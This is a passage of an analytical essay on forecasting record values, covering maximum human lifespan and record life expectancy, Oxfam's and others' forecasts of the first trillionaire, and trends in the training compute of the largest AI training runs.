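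| 110 and over | above 180, if it is finite | 131 to no upper limit |

The estimated limit on lifespan depends heavily on which ages the analyst includes, but the lower ends of the intervals vary much less. In *Human mortality at extreme age*, the same statisticians used data from Italy, France and the international database, and calculated that a test would have an 88 per cent chance of detecting a limit at 130. They found no sign of one, so a limit below about 130 is implausible. They estimated that people older than 108 have a 49 per cent chance of surviving each additional year.

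In *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, Robben and Kleinow (2026) used records of everyone aged 90 and over in Belgium and the Netherlands from 1995 to 2022, and corrected for the way people enter and leave the data. They again found a finite limit, with a median of 117.3 years across social groups in Belgium and 117.7 in the Netherlands. But their fits start at age 100, well below the 109 or so that Belzile and colleagues think necessary.

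The results by group also make it hard to interpret these numbers as biological limits. People who lived alone at 100 had an estimated limit about four years higher than people in care homes. The model gives every group the same shape and lets only the scale vary, so any group that survives better just after 100 gets a higher limit. The difference probably arises because frail people move into care homes, rather than because care homes lower the greatest possible age.

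The case for a limit near 115 or 120 therefore looks weak, though there are too few data on people over 115 to rule out a slow rise in the risk of death. The two sides disagree more about the word "limit" than about forecasts, and neither expects anyone to reach 130 soon.

### A line that broke its ceilings

Life expectancy at birth, as statistical offices usually publish it, is the average age at which people would die if they faced a single year's death rates throughout their lives. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) took the highest national figure for each year and found that it had risen by about three months per year for 160 years, from a little over 45 years for Swedish women in 1840 to 84.6 for Japanese women in 2000.

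Record life expectancy has repeatedly passed the limits experts set for it. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where women had passed that figure in 1921. In 1936 he and Alfred Lotka raised the limit to 69.93, and women in Iceland passed that within about five years. A later case is less clear. In 1990 Olshansky and colleagues concluded that life expectancy for both sexes together would not exceed 85. Japanese women reached 85.2 in 2002, but Japanese men and women together still averaged about 84 in 2024.

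Forecasters usually set these ceilings by asking how far death rates could plausibly fall with the methods of the day. Extending the straight line involved no such reasoning, but it forecast better for most of the century. It succeeded where Stine's extrapolation of speed failed, partly because it assumed a constant yearly gain rather than an accelerating one.

### Signs of slowing

The line has since been too high. Extending it from Japan's 2000 figure at 0.24 years per year gives 89.2 in 2019 and 90.4 in 2024. The official life expectancy for Japanese women was 87.4 and 87.1 in those years, and no other large country had a higher one. The pandemic explains little of the gap, since most of it had opened by 2019. Between 2000 and 2019, life expectancy for Japanese women rose by about 1.5 years per decade, compared with the 2.4 the line implies.

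Some demographers had seen a bend much earlier. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace varied with the causes of progress, and that gains against heart disease came more slowly than the earlier gains against infections. Medford (2017), in *Best-practice life expectancy*, found a break in the trend around 1955 for women and 1950 for men, when so few children died that reducing child deaths further could add little. But the rise in record life expectancy at 65 sped up later, as treatment of heart disease improved.

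A straight-line rise in life expectancy gets harder to sustain as people live longer. When life expectancy was about 50, cutting death rates at every age by 1 per cent added roughly 0.2 years. At Japan's present level it adds roughly 0.1, because most of the people saved are already old. To keep life expectancy rising by 0.24 years per year, death rates must therefore fall by more than 2 per cent a year, about twice the rate needed when life expectancy was about 50.

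In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, Olshansky and colleagues examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They thought survival to 100 was unlikely to exceed 15 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men unless medicine could slow ageing.

In 2025 José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas published forecasts in *PNAS* of life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. They followed each year's births through life instead of combining the death rates of a single year. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Using six forecasting methods, they predicted that the rise for those born later would be 37 to 52 per cent slower, and that no birth year would reach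 an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown came from deaths under age five, most of which are already known, so that part is not really a forecast.

Supporters of the straight line have two answers. The first is that the trend has not slowed. *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2021) argued that life expectancy in the leading countries was still rising by almost 2.5 years a decade, which is hard to reconcile with the Japanese figures since 2000. The second is that forecasts based on past death rates cannot include treatments nobody has invented yet, and that Dublin's forecast was wrong for this reason. This argument is better, but it justifies widening the range of a forecast rather than keeping the old slope. Slower gains also don't mean that life expectancy has reached a ceiling, since Japanese women gained nearly three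 years between 2000 and 2019.

### Why the average was easier to forecast

Even after the line bent, it was only about three years too high after 24 years. The main reason is that luck nearly cancels in an average. Ages at death in a rich country have a standard deviation of roughly 14 years. With 400,000 deaths, about the number of Japanese women who died in 2000, the sampling error of the average is

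14 / √400,000 = 0.02 years

or about eight days. The yearly gain was more than ten times that. For the oldest person to die each year, the exponential distribution gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 years, which is eleven times the yearly rise that Dong and colleagues found before 1995. A few years are enough to measure the trend in the average, but the yearly maximum needs decades.

Chance can still put a small country on top. In Iceland, where roughly 1,200 women die each year, the same calculation gives a sampling error of about 0.4 years. Bad records can also put a country on top. For a few of the years in Medford's data, eastern European countries had the highest life expectancy, but he judged the figures too high and used the runner-up.

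The other reason is that leading countries have close followers. Norway, New Zealand, Iceland, Sweden and Japan all held the women's record at some point after 1900, and when one slowed down, another was close enough to take over. Vaccines, antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs spread between countries, so life expectancies tend to rise together. The next country to lead already exists and is usually only a year or two behind, whereas an envelope curve for vehicles depends on somebody inventing a successor. Nobody can continue from the age Calment reached, because each person starts again from birth.

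For the same reason, the record trend is a poor guide to any one country. Oeppen and Vaupel attributed the apparent levelling off of life expectancy in some countries to leaders falling behind while others caught up. Medford cites evidence that life expectancy rises faster in countries further below the international average, and warns that extrapolating each country's own trend makes the differences between countries grow without end. Some demographers therefore forecast the record first and then each country's gap from it.

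Even in Japan, the record holder, women's life expectancy did not follow the record line. It rose by 0.58 years per year between 1947 and 2000, more than twice the slope of the line, and by 0.15 years per year between 2000 and 2019. In the United States, life expectancy for both sexes together rose from 78.7 years in 2010 to 79.0 in 2024, while the line would have risen by more than three years.

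## The richest person and the first trillionaire

Forecasts of record life expectancy did fairly well because luck nearly cancels in an average and the leading countries were close together. The world's largest fortune has neither advantage. It belongs to one person, usually depends on the shares of one or two companies, and in December 2026 was more than twice the size of the next largest. Since the 1990s, journalists and campaigners have nevertheless forecast when someone would first have at least $1,000 billion. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire on 12 June 2026.

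### The forecasts and their sums

All the sums use compound growth. If a fortune of W billion dollars grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years until it reaches a trillion is

ln(1000 / W) / ln(1 + g)

In 1999 *Wired* magazine projected Bill Gates's fortune forward from $72.2 billion at 58.2 per cent a year, which would take it to a trillion dollars in 5.7 years, in 2005. The fortune had grown at roughly that rate since Microsoft, the company Gates co-founded, listed its shares in 1986. The New York Times had made a similar calculation starting from $42 billion. The Independent's *What you can buy for a trillion dollars* repeated that calculation but warned that the growth would not last. At *Wired*'s rate, Gates would have had a quadrillion dollars by 2020, more than all the wealth in the world.

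Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, was more cautious in 2017. *The World Could See Its First Trillionaire in the Next 25 Years* (Zillman, 2017) reported that Oxfam started with Gates's $75 billion and assumed growth of 11 per cent a year, the rate at which the largest fortunes had grown since 2009. With those figures, the formula gives 24.8 years. In January 2024 Oxfam forecast one trillionaire within ten years. In January 2025 it used a growth rate of 25 per cent and forecast five trillionaires within ten years.

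| Forecast | Start and yearly growth | Trillionaires expected | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, late 1990s | $42 billion, 58% | Gates, within 7 years | About 20 years too early |
| *Wired*, 1999 | $72.2 billion, 58.2% | Gates, in 2005 | 21 years too early |
| Oxfam, 2017 | $75 billion, 11% | One, in about 25 years | About 15 years too late |
| Oxfam, 2024 | – | One within 10 years | Right, after two and a half years |
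| Oxfam, 2025 | Five richest men, 25% | Five within 10 years | One so far, and only briefly |

Oxfam's 2017 forecast was formally correct because it said "within" 25 years, but it assumed a growth rate that was far too low. To predict June 2026, *Wired* needed a rate of about 10 per cent but used 58. Oxfam needed about 32 per cent but used 11, which would have been nearly right for *Wired*'s forecast.

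The date is very sensitive to the rate. A fortune of $75 billion takes 53 years to reach a trillion at 5 per cent, 34 years at 8 per cent, 25 at 11 per cent and 12 at 25 per cent. Nobody can measure the long-run growth of one person's wealth to within a few percentage points, so a single date has little meaning. (The forecasts also used different dollars. American prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so nobody has yet had a trillion of *Wired*'s dollars.)

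### Above a trillion and below it again

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, began trading in New York on 12 June at $150 a share, 11 per cent above the offering price. South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026) puts Musk's fortune after the listing at almost $1.05 trillion, more than three times that of Larry Page of Google, then the second-richest person.

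Musk's fortune fell back below a trillion dollars within two weeks (Compton, 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*). Young (2026), in *Elon Musk loses his trillionaire crown as SpaceX and Tesla shares slide*, put it at $957 billion. Musk became a trillionaire again on 5 October, but by 8 October his fortune was down to $987 billion (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days*). In early December, Forbes put it at $890 billion and the Bloomberg index at a little over $900 billion (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, *BBI*). A chart of the running maximum would have stayed above a trillion dollars the whole time.

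Most of this movement comes from SpaceX's share price. Musk owns about 4.76 billion SpaceX shares by Burleigh's count, some of them not yet vested, so each $1 change in the price changes his fortune by almost $5 billion. At October's price of about $162, his shares were worth about $770 billion, more than three-quarters of the total. Noveliana (2026) reports in *10 Orang Terkaya di Dunia Desember 2026, Jensen Huang Terdepak* that Tesla, Musk's car company, is due to merge with SpaceX at the end of December 2026, so almost his whole fortune may soon depend on one share price.

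Before the listing, SpaceX had no daily price and Musk's fortune moved in jumps. A new valuation of the company added $168 billion to it overnight in December 2025 (Burleigh, 2025, *Elon Musk’s wealth has soared past $600 billion*). By 26 December the Forbes figure was $752 billion, up 58 per cent in a month (Fadhlurrahman, 2025, *10 Richest People in the World December 2025, Elon Musk Ranks First*). A growth rate measured up to November would have produced a quite different forecast from one measured up to December.

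### Growth measured on the winners

Oxfam defended its 2025 method in *Who wants to be a trillionaire?* (Maitland, 2025). The charity took the five richest men: Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Bernard Arnault of the luxury group LVMH, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It averaged the growth in their wealth over five years, after inflation, and applied the resulting 25 per cent to each of them.

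Maitland conceded that there is no agreed way to forecast trillionaires, but argued that other methods gave the same answer. Using an annualised rate, which allows for compounding, also produced five trillionaires. So did starting in 2022 instead of 2019, or giving each of the 17 people with over $100 billion their own past growth rate. Using individual rates for the entire Forbes list produced 28. Oxfam rejected that result because many people on the list had become rich through a one-off event. It thought the fortunes of the very richest were the most likely to keep growing at the same pace, and that averaging five rates would control for outliers.

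The reason for rejecting the 28 is good, but it also applies to the five. All of these checks use the past growth of people who are rich now, which leaves out anyone whose shares collapsed in the same years, and averaging five winners does not remove that selection bias.

The effect can be large. Suppose 100 people start with equal fortunes, the typical fortune does not grow, and each one fluctuates independently with a volatility of 35 per cent a year, which is plausible for a holding in one technology company. After five years, the top five will have grown by about 37 per cent a year on average, entirely through luck. Real fortunes start out unequal, which weakens the effect, and some founders do run better companies. But because of regression to the mean, growth of 25 per cent a year among the winners is weak evidence of how their fortunes will grow over the next ten years.

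For comparison, Oxfam's own chart shows the combined wealth of all billionaires rising from just over $2 trillion in 2000 to more than $14 trillion in 2024, in constant dollars, or about 8 per cent a year. Even that rate overstates how fast individual fortunes grew, because the total includes people who became billionaires after 2000.

The number five also depends partly on the method. At 25 per cent a year, a fortune of $107 billion grows to a trillion dollars in ten years. Most of the 17 people above $100 billion would probably have counted as future trillionaires if Oxfam had applied its rate to them too.

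The five fortunes have since diverged. Scripps News (2026) lists the Forbes figures for March 2026, and InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) gives those for 1 December. The last column shows the growth each man would need from then, without adjusting for inflation, to have $1 trillion by January 2035.

| | March 2026 | December 2026 | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
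| Musk | $839 billion | $890 billion | Passed in June 2026 |
| Bezos | $224 billion | $377 billion | 13% |
| Zuckerberg | $222 billion | $218 billion | 21% |
| Ellison | $190 billion | $150 billion | 26% |
| Arnault | $171 billion | Under $150 billion | Over 26% |

The forecast could still come true, but Ellison's and Arnault's fortunes would now have to grow faster than the already generous rate Oxfam assumed. Musk's fortune grew much faster than that rate. Forbes estimated it at $342 billion in March 2025, which would reach a trillion around the end of 2029 at 25 per cent a year.

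### The title changes hands

*Wired*'s forecast went wrong quickly. Gates's fortune briefly reached $100 billion in April 1999 but was $85 billion in September, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Gates Remains King on Forbes' List of Richest Americans* (1999). Webster (2000) noted in *Wired* that by April 2000 Microsoft's shares had fallen so far that Ellison's Oracle shares were worth more than Gates's Microsoft shares. In March 2005, when Gates, by the forecast, should have had close to $1 trillion, Forbes put his fortune at $45.5 billion (Low (2005), *Gates Holds Top Spot on Billionaire's List*).

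Gates also gave more than $35 billion to the Gates foundation by 2019 and sold Microsoft shares to buy other things. Ngo (2025), in *Bill Gates could have dethroned Elon Musk as world's richest person*, reports that if Gates had kept all his original shares, they would have been worth $1.2 trillion in June 2025. They were worth around $200 million before the 1986 listing, so they grew by about 25 per cent a year over 39 years. That is an extraordinary return, but it is less than half of *Wired*'s rate and would have made Gates a trillionaire roughly twenty years later than *Wired* projected.

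Lists of the richest people change a lot within a decade. In January 2016, Fortune (2016) listed the top ten as Gates, Amancio Ortega, Warren Buffett, Bezos, David Koch, Charles Koch, Ellison, Zuckerberg, Michael Bloomberg and Ingvar Kamprad. Only Buffett, Bezos, Ellison and Zuckerberg were still in the Forbes top ten in December 2026. Musk had less than the $39.3 billion needed for tenth place in 2016, so a forecast based on that top ten would have left out the eventual trillionaire.

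The largest fortune rose tenfold between those two lists, from $87.4 billion to $890 billion. Among the four people who stayed in the top ten, Bezos had the fastest growth, at 6.7-fold. The combined wealth of whoever was in the top ten rose about fivefold. The record can grow faster than any fortune already at the top because someone whose wealth is rising faster can overtake the current holder. Oxfam's 2017 calculation did not account for this because it used the growth of people already at the top.

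Turnover can be much faster than that. When Carlos Slim, the Mexican telecoms investor, caught up with Gates at about $59 billion, a Forbes reporter said that who was richer depended on the day (techpartner.news' *Gates tops Forbes rich list again*). Ellison gained $101 billion after one Oracle earnings report in September 2025 and briefly became the richest person in the world, but fifteen months later he was tenth. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, fell to 14th in November 2026 after the company's shares lost a quarter of their value.

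### What a Pareto tail predicts

A statistician would start from the whole rich list. Large fortunes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, and two counts are enough for a rough estimate of its tail index:

α = ln(number above the lower mark / number above the higher mark) / ln(higher mark / lower mark)

In March 2019, Fortune (2019) reported about 2,800 billionaires, of whom 145 had more than $10 billion. That gives an α of 1.29. According to Particle News (2026), Forbes's list of March 2026 had 3,428 billionaires, of whom 20 had more than $100 billion. That gives an α of 1.12. The tail seems to have become heavier, though the counts come from different publishers and cover different parts of the tail.

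In a Pareto tail with exponent α, the largest of n billionaires' fortunes has an even chance of being below (n / ln 2)^(1/α) billion dollars. With the 2026 figures, this is about $2 trillion, and the chance that the largest fortune is no bigger than Musk's $839 billion is about 16 per cent. Musk's lead over second place is also unsurprising. The largest fortune is more than r times the second largest with probability r^(−α), so a lead as big as Musk's, who had 3.3 times as much as Page, would occur in about 27 per cent of such lists.

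For 2019, the odd year, the same calculation gives a middle estimate of about $640 billion for the largest fortune. Bezos had $145.6 billion, a result with a probability of only 1 per cent. The calculation also gives a one-in-three chance that such a list would already have included a trillionaire. The very top of the 2019 list was therefore much thinner than a Pareto tail fitted lower down would predict. Still, anyone who did this calculation in 2019 would have known that a trillionaire could emerge without any change in the world economy, which was not obvious from a record of $145.6 billion.

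With an α of 1.12, the mean value for the largest fortune is about $13 trillion, close to two-thirds of what all billionaires own. The mean is useless as a forecast here, so a forecaster should give the median and a range.

The largest fortune should also grow with the number of billionaires, n, in proportion to n^(1/α). With an α of 1.29, doubling the number raises the expected largest fortune by about 70 per cent. Hypertextbook lists 298 billionaires in 1999 and 691 in 2005, so the largest fortune should have nearly doubled, but it fell by almost half. From 2005 to 2026 the number of billionaires rose fivefold, which should have raised the largest fortune from Gates's $45.5 billion to about $160 billion, less than a fifth of what Musk had. The rule gives an average over many lists, but there is only one, so luck and changes in α can easily outweigh the effect of a higher count. The count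 can also rise because the rich got richer, rather than because more people became rich.

### Random growth

A snapshot of the tail contains no dates. To get those, economists model how fortunes move. In the usual model, each fortune grows by a random percentage every year, and some holders die or drop out and ordinary newcomers replace them. If σ is the yearly volatility, δ is the share of holders replaced each year, and log fortunes have no drift relative to the economy, the distribution settles into a Pareto tail with

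α = √(2δ) / σ

If 2 per cent of holders are replaced each year and volatility is 15 per cent, α is 1.33. Raising the volatility to 18 per cent lowers α to 1.11. A small change in how much luck varies from year to year therefore makes a large difference to the biggest fortunes, even if nobody becomes more skilled.

Xavier Gabaix, Jean-Michel Lasry, Pierre-Louis Lions and Benjamin Moll found in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016) that the standard model adjusts far too slowly to explain the rise in top American incomes since about 1980. In the version above, half of the adjustment to a new volatility takes about 35 years, so that version could not explain a shift in the tail between 2019 and 2026. They proposed two additions to the model. Some people, such as the founders of successful start-ups, may temporarily have a very high growth rate. Growth may also depend on how high somebody already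 is in the distribution, for example because new technology favours those at the top. Musk's career looks like the fast-growing type, but that type is much easier to recognise afterwards.

The simple model can be applied to a group of ten people with $150 billion each, a volatility of 35 per cent and no growth in the median fortune. Each has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching $1 trillion within ten years. If their fortunes move independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches it is about 60 per cent. Technology shares tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that chance, and any general growth raises it. Oxfam's 2024 forecast of one trillionaire within a decade was therefore reasonable as a statement about the group. Five trillionaires would require several of these unlikely gains in the same decade, or a boom that raises everyone's wealth.

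### The top fortune and the top share

Oxfam presented its trillionaires as a sign of growing inequality, so it is worth checking whether the largest fortune follows the share of wealth held by a fixed top fraction of adults. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001 per cent of adults, fewer than 60,000 people, held almost 4 per cent of the world's wealth in 1995 and just over 6 per cent in 2025.

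The two measures agree on the direction over those thirty years, but over shorter periods the record is almost useless as a guide. The largest fortune nearly halved between 1999 and 2005, while the number of billionaires more than doubled. In the year to March 2026, Musk's fortune grew by 145 per cent, from $342 billion to $839 billion. Forbes's total for all billionaires rose by $4 trillion to $20.1 trillion, according to The Spokesman-Review (2026), and without Musk the increase was about 22 per cent.

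One person's fortune is too small a part of the total to change the top share much. UBS, the Swiss bank, counted more than 3,300 billionaires in 2026 with a combined $19.7 trillion, as CNN الاقتصادية's *عدد المليارديرات في العالم 2026.. كم تبلغ ثرواتهم؟* (2026) reported. Musk's $890 billion was about 4.5 per cent of that, and a smaller part of what the top 0.001 per cent own, since that group includes many people with less than a billion dollars. If his fortune doubled and nothing else changed, it would set a historic record, but the group's share would rise only from about 6.1 per cent to less than 6.4. The top share could also rise for years through gains spread over thousands of people, without any new record.

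The top share of wealth is far harder to measure than Musk's fortune, which can be estimated from share prices. Researchers have to estimate the top share from surveys, tax data and the rich lists themselves, and much private wealth is hidden.

### Why the largest fortune can still matter

The record is still worth watching. A hundred people with $10 billion each have as much money as one trillionaire, but they have to agree before they can use it together. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, a purchase that very few people could have led with their own money. Oxfam argued in 2017 that some of the super-rich use their wealth to buy political influence. If political power depends on what one person can do alone, the largest fortune, or the largest few, will be a better measure of it than the top share.

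How large a fortune someone needs depends on the kind of power they want. Musk became a trillionaire again (Burleigh (2026), *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*) in the same week that *Fortune* reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had spent $102 million to fight a proposed Californian tax on billionaires. That is about 0.05 per cent of Brin's wealth. Thousands of people could afford a campaign of that size, so for campaign spending the number of billionaires matters more than the record fortune. The record fortune matters a great deal when the aim is to buy a social network or a large company.

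A paper fortune is also hard to spend. The investor Ray Dalio makes this point in Burleigh's account of the October fall, and Musk similarly said that being a trillionaire meant owning a percentage of companies, not having money in a bank. Selling hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of SpaceX shares would lower their price and weaken Musk's control of the company. But much of Musk's power comes from that control, which was the same when his fortune was $890 billion in December as when it was $1.05 trillion in June.

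## The largest AI training run

To train an AI model, a developer uses computers to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on its training data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Unlike the size of a fortune, this number is fixed once the run is finished. The training compute of the largest known run rose from about 5 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a billionfold increase.

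Forecasters have extrapolated this record at two main rates. The first, about 11-fold a year, was already too high by 2020. The second, about 5-fold a year, predicted the 2025 record well, but leading developers now rarely publish the figures needed to check it.

### How to estimate a run

The best method is to count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for a large public database of AI models, gives a rule for language models:

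training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

A token is a word or part of a word. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

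If a developer describes only the hardware, the sum is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, usually 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. The two methods can agree closely. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom, the hardware sum gives 5.0 × 10^17 operations and counting gives 4.7 × 10^17.

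When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't serve as evidence that more compute produces better scores, because they rely on that assumption.

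Forecasters chose compute partly because they could measure it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) names algorithms, data and compute as the sources of AI progress, and notes that the first two are hard to track. It tracks the compute used to train a single model rather than the size of the biggest data centre, because single-model compute seemed most closely related to how powerful the best models are.

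### The 11-fold trend

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but added that cost would eventually limit it and that past trends could not show when. Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long experiments could keep growing so fast.

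In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of continuing the trend at the rates Google charged for its AI chips. The largest run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than American GDP by June 2026. Because the computing used doubles every 3.4 months on this trend, halving its price would delay these dates by only 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser also estimated that by December 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the supply tenfold, that date would be only one year later.

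They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is roughly 10^20 operations). The trend line for that date was at 20,000.

Extending the same line to July 2025 gives 4.7 × 10^29 operations. That month xAI released its Grok 4 model, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 900, or three powers of ten. Starting from AlphaGo Zero instead of the fitted line widens the error to 4.7 powers of ten, because AlphaGo Zero was about 50 times above the line.

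Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break but too pessimistic about what would follow. They expected progress to rely on better algorithms and more modest increases in compute, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips. But the compute used in the largest run grew more than 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Their budget ruled out sustained 11-fold growth, but growth at less than half that rate was still possible.

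### Five-fold growth, and what the figure depends on

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. The trend is fitted to a top-k series of models that were among the five largest when they came out, so one unusual model affects it less than it would a trend fitted to single records.

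The table shows how much such choices matter. The first three rows each join two record holders. The others come from an Epoch AI analysis of data up to May 2024. In that analysis, a model counts as "notable" if it is widely cited, widely used, historically important or the best of its time on a recognised test.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single largest, AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 2012–2017 | 12-fold |
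| Single largest, AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 | 2017–2025 | 2.9-fold |
| Single largest, GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 2020–2025 | 4.3-fold |
| Five largest at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold |
| Ten largest | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold |
| Twenty largest | 2010–2024 | 5.4-fold |
| Ten largest, later period | 2018–2024 | 3.3-fold |
| The same without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold |
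| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold |
| Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0-fold |

The estimated growth rate is almost the same whether the series includes five models or twenty. It depends much more on the start date and on whether the series includes two AlphaGo systems, which used most of their compute to generate games to learn from. Over five years, growth of 5.3-fold a year gives a training run 11 times larger than growth of 3.3-fold a year.

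Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed around 2018 because researchers had until then been catching up with existing hardware. Training runs beyond about 10^22 operations needed large dedicated clusters. The 9.5-fold figure for language models also reflects catching up, since these models started small and reached the overall frontier only around 2020. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from Lohn and Musser's research centre, likewise concluded that growth had slowed by the early 2020s.

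The row for all notable models is the most reassuring. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put their growth rate at 4.4-fold, almost as high as that of the largest models. The similar rates suggest drift and not just more attempts, although notable models are not a random sample of all models.

Like a record series, a top-k series can hide a shift to smaller models. When k is 5, a model enters only if it is larger than the fifth-largest so far, so when developers release smaller models, the chart gains fewer points and no low ones.

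In May 2024 Epoch AI recommended a baseline forecast of 4-fold to 5-fold annual growth in training compute. It had checked these rates by extrapolating from GPT-3 to predict the size of two later models, but it had estimated the rates from data that included those models. With only data from before GPT-3, the rate would have been 3.2-fold or 6.9-fold a year, depending on the series. The prediction for December 2023 would then have been between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

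Grok 4 was a fairer test because it came afterwards. The largest run at the end of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year would raise that to between 4.5 and 6.5 × 10^26 by July 2025, and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 falls within this narrow range. No other forecast of the record has done as well, though this is only one success and the estimates for both runs are uncertain.

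### GPT-5 used less

The training compute of the best models did not keep pace with that of the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At 5-fold growth a year, training compute would have increased 56-fold over that period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although each earlier whole-number version had used around 100 times as much as the one before.

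Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers train models. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to improve its behaviour and skills, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found new ways to post-train models to reason step by step, and these could give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched for $22 million. OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, probably lacked the time and data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

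OpenAI's new flagship model needed less compute, counting only the final training run. The company was doing more computing overall, as its total spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Epoch AI analyst Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of 10^27 operations until 2027. GPT-6 came out in 2026, but the published figures are not enough to check either forecast. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

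On the 5-fold line, the record should have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. Instead, it has stayed level for 17 months, which could mean that growth has slowed or that developers have stopped publishing. OpenAI had enough hardware for a larger run. A quarter of the chips it had at the end of 2025, running for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Based on that capacity, I think the true record has probably passed 10^27.

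### A record made of estimates

Nobody outside the AI companies can be sure which training run is the largest. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how far off they could be, with 90 per cent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its manual gives GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware.

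Estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4.5 vary widely with the method. An estimate based on test scores gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations. To estimate the cost of training separately, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so at 35 per cent utilisation this gives between 1.1 and 5 × 10^26. Combining both low or both high values exaggerates the range somewhat, but even the lower end is well above the estimate from test scores, and the upper end equals the figure for Grok 4. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is also too close to Grok 4 to be confident which run was larger.

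In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 operations in training. Eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. As of May 2026, Epoch had little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. Such gaps also affect the estimated growth rate. If an estimate at one end of a five-year series is wrong by a factor of three, estimated growth of 5-fold a year could actually be anywhere from 4-fold to 6.2-fold.

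The record can also change retroactively. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and warns that recent and undisclosed figures may change. One disclosure about a model from 2025 could add a record to the middle of the chart.

### How long a run can last

For the trend in training compute to continue, runs must use more chips, faster chips or more time. Epoch AI measured how much each contributed to growth among the ten largest models at each date since 2018. Each year, the number of chips in a run rose 1.69-fold, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Longer runs therefore supplied about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

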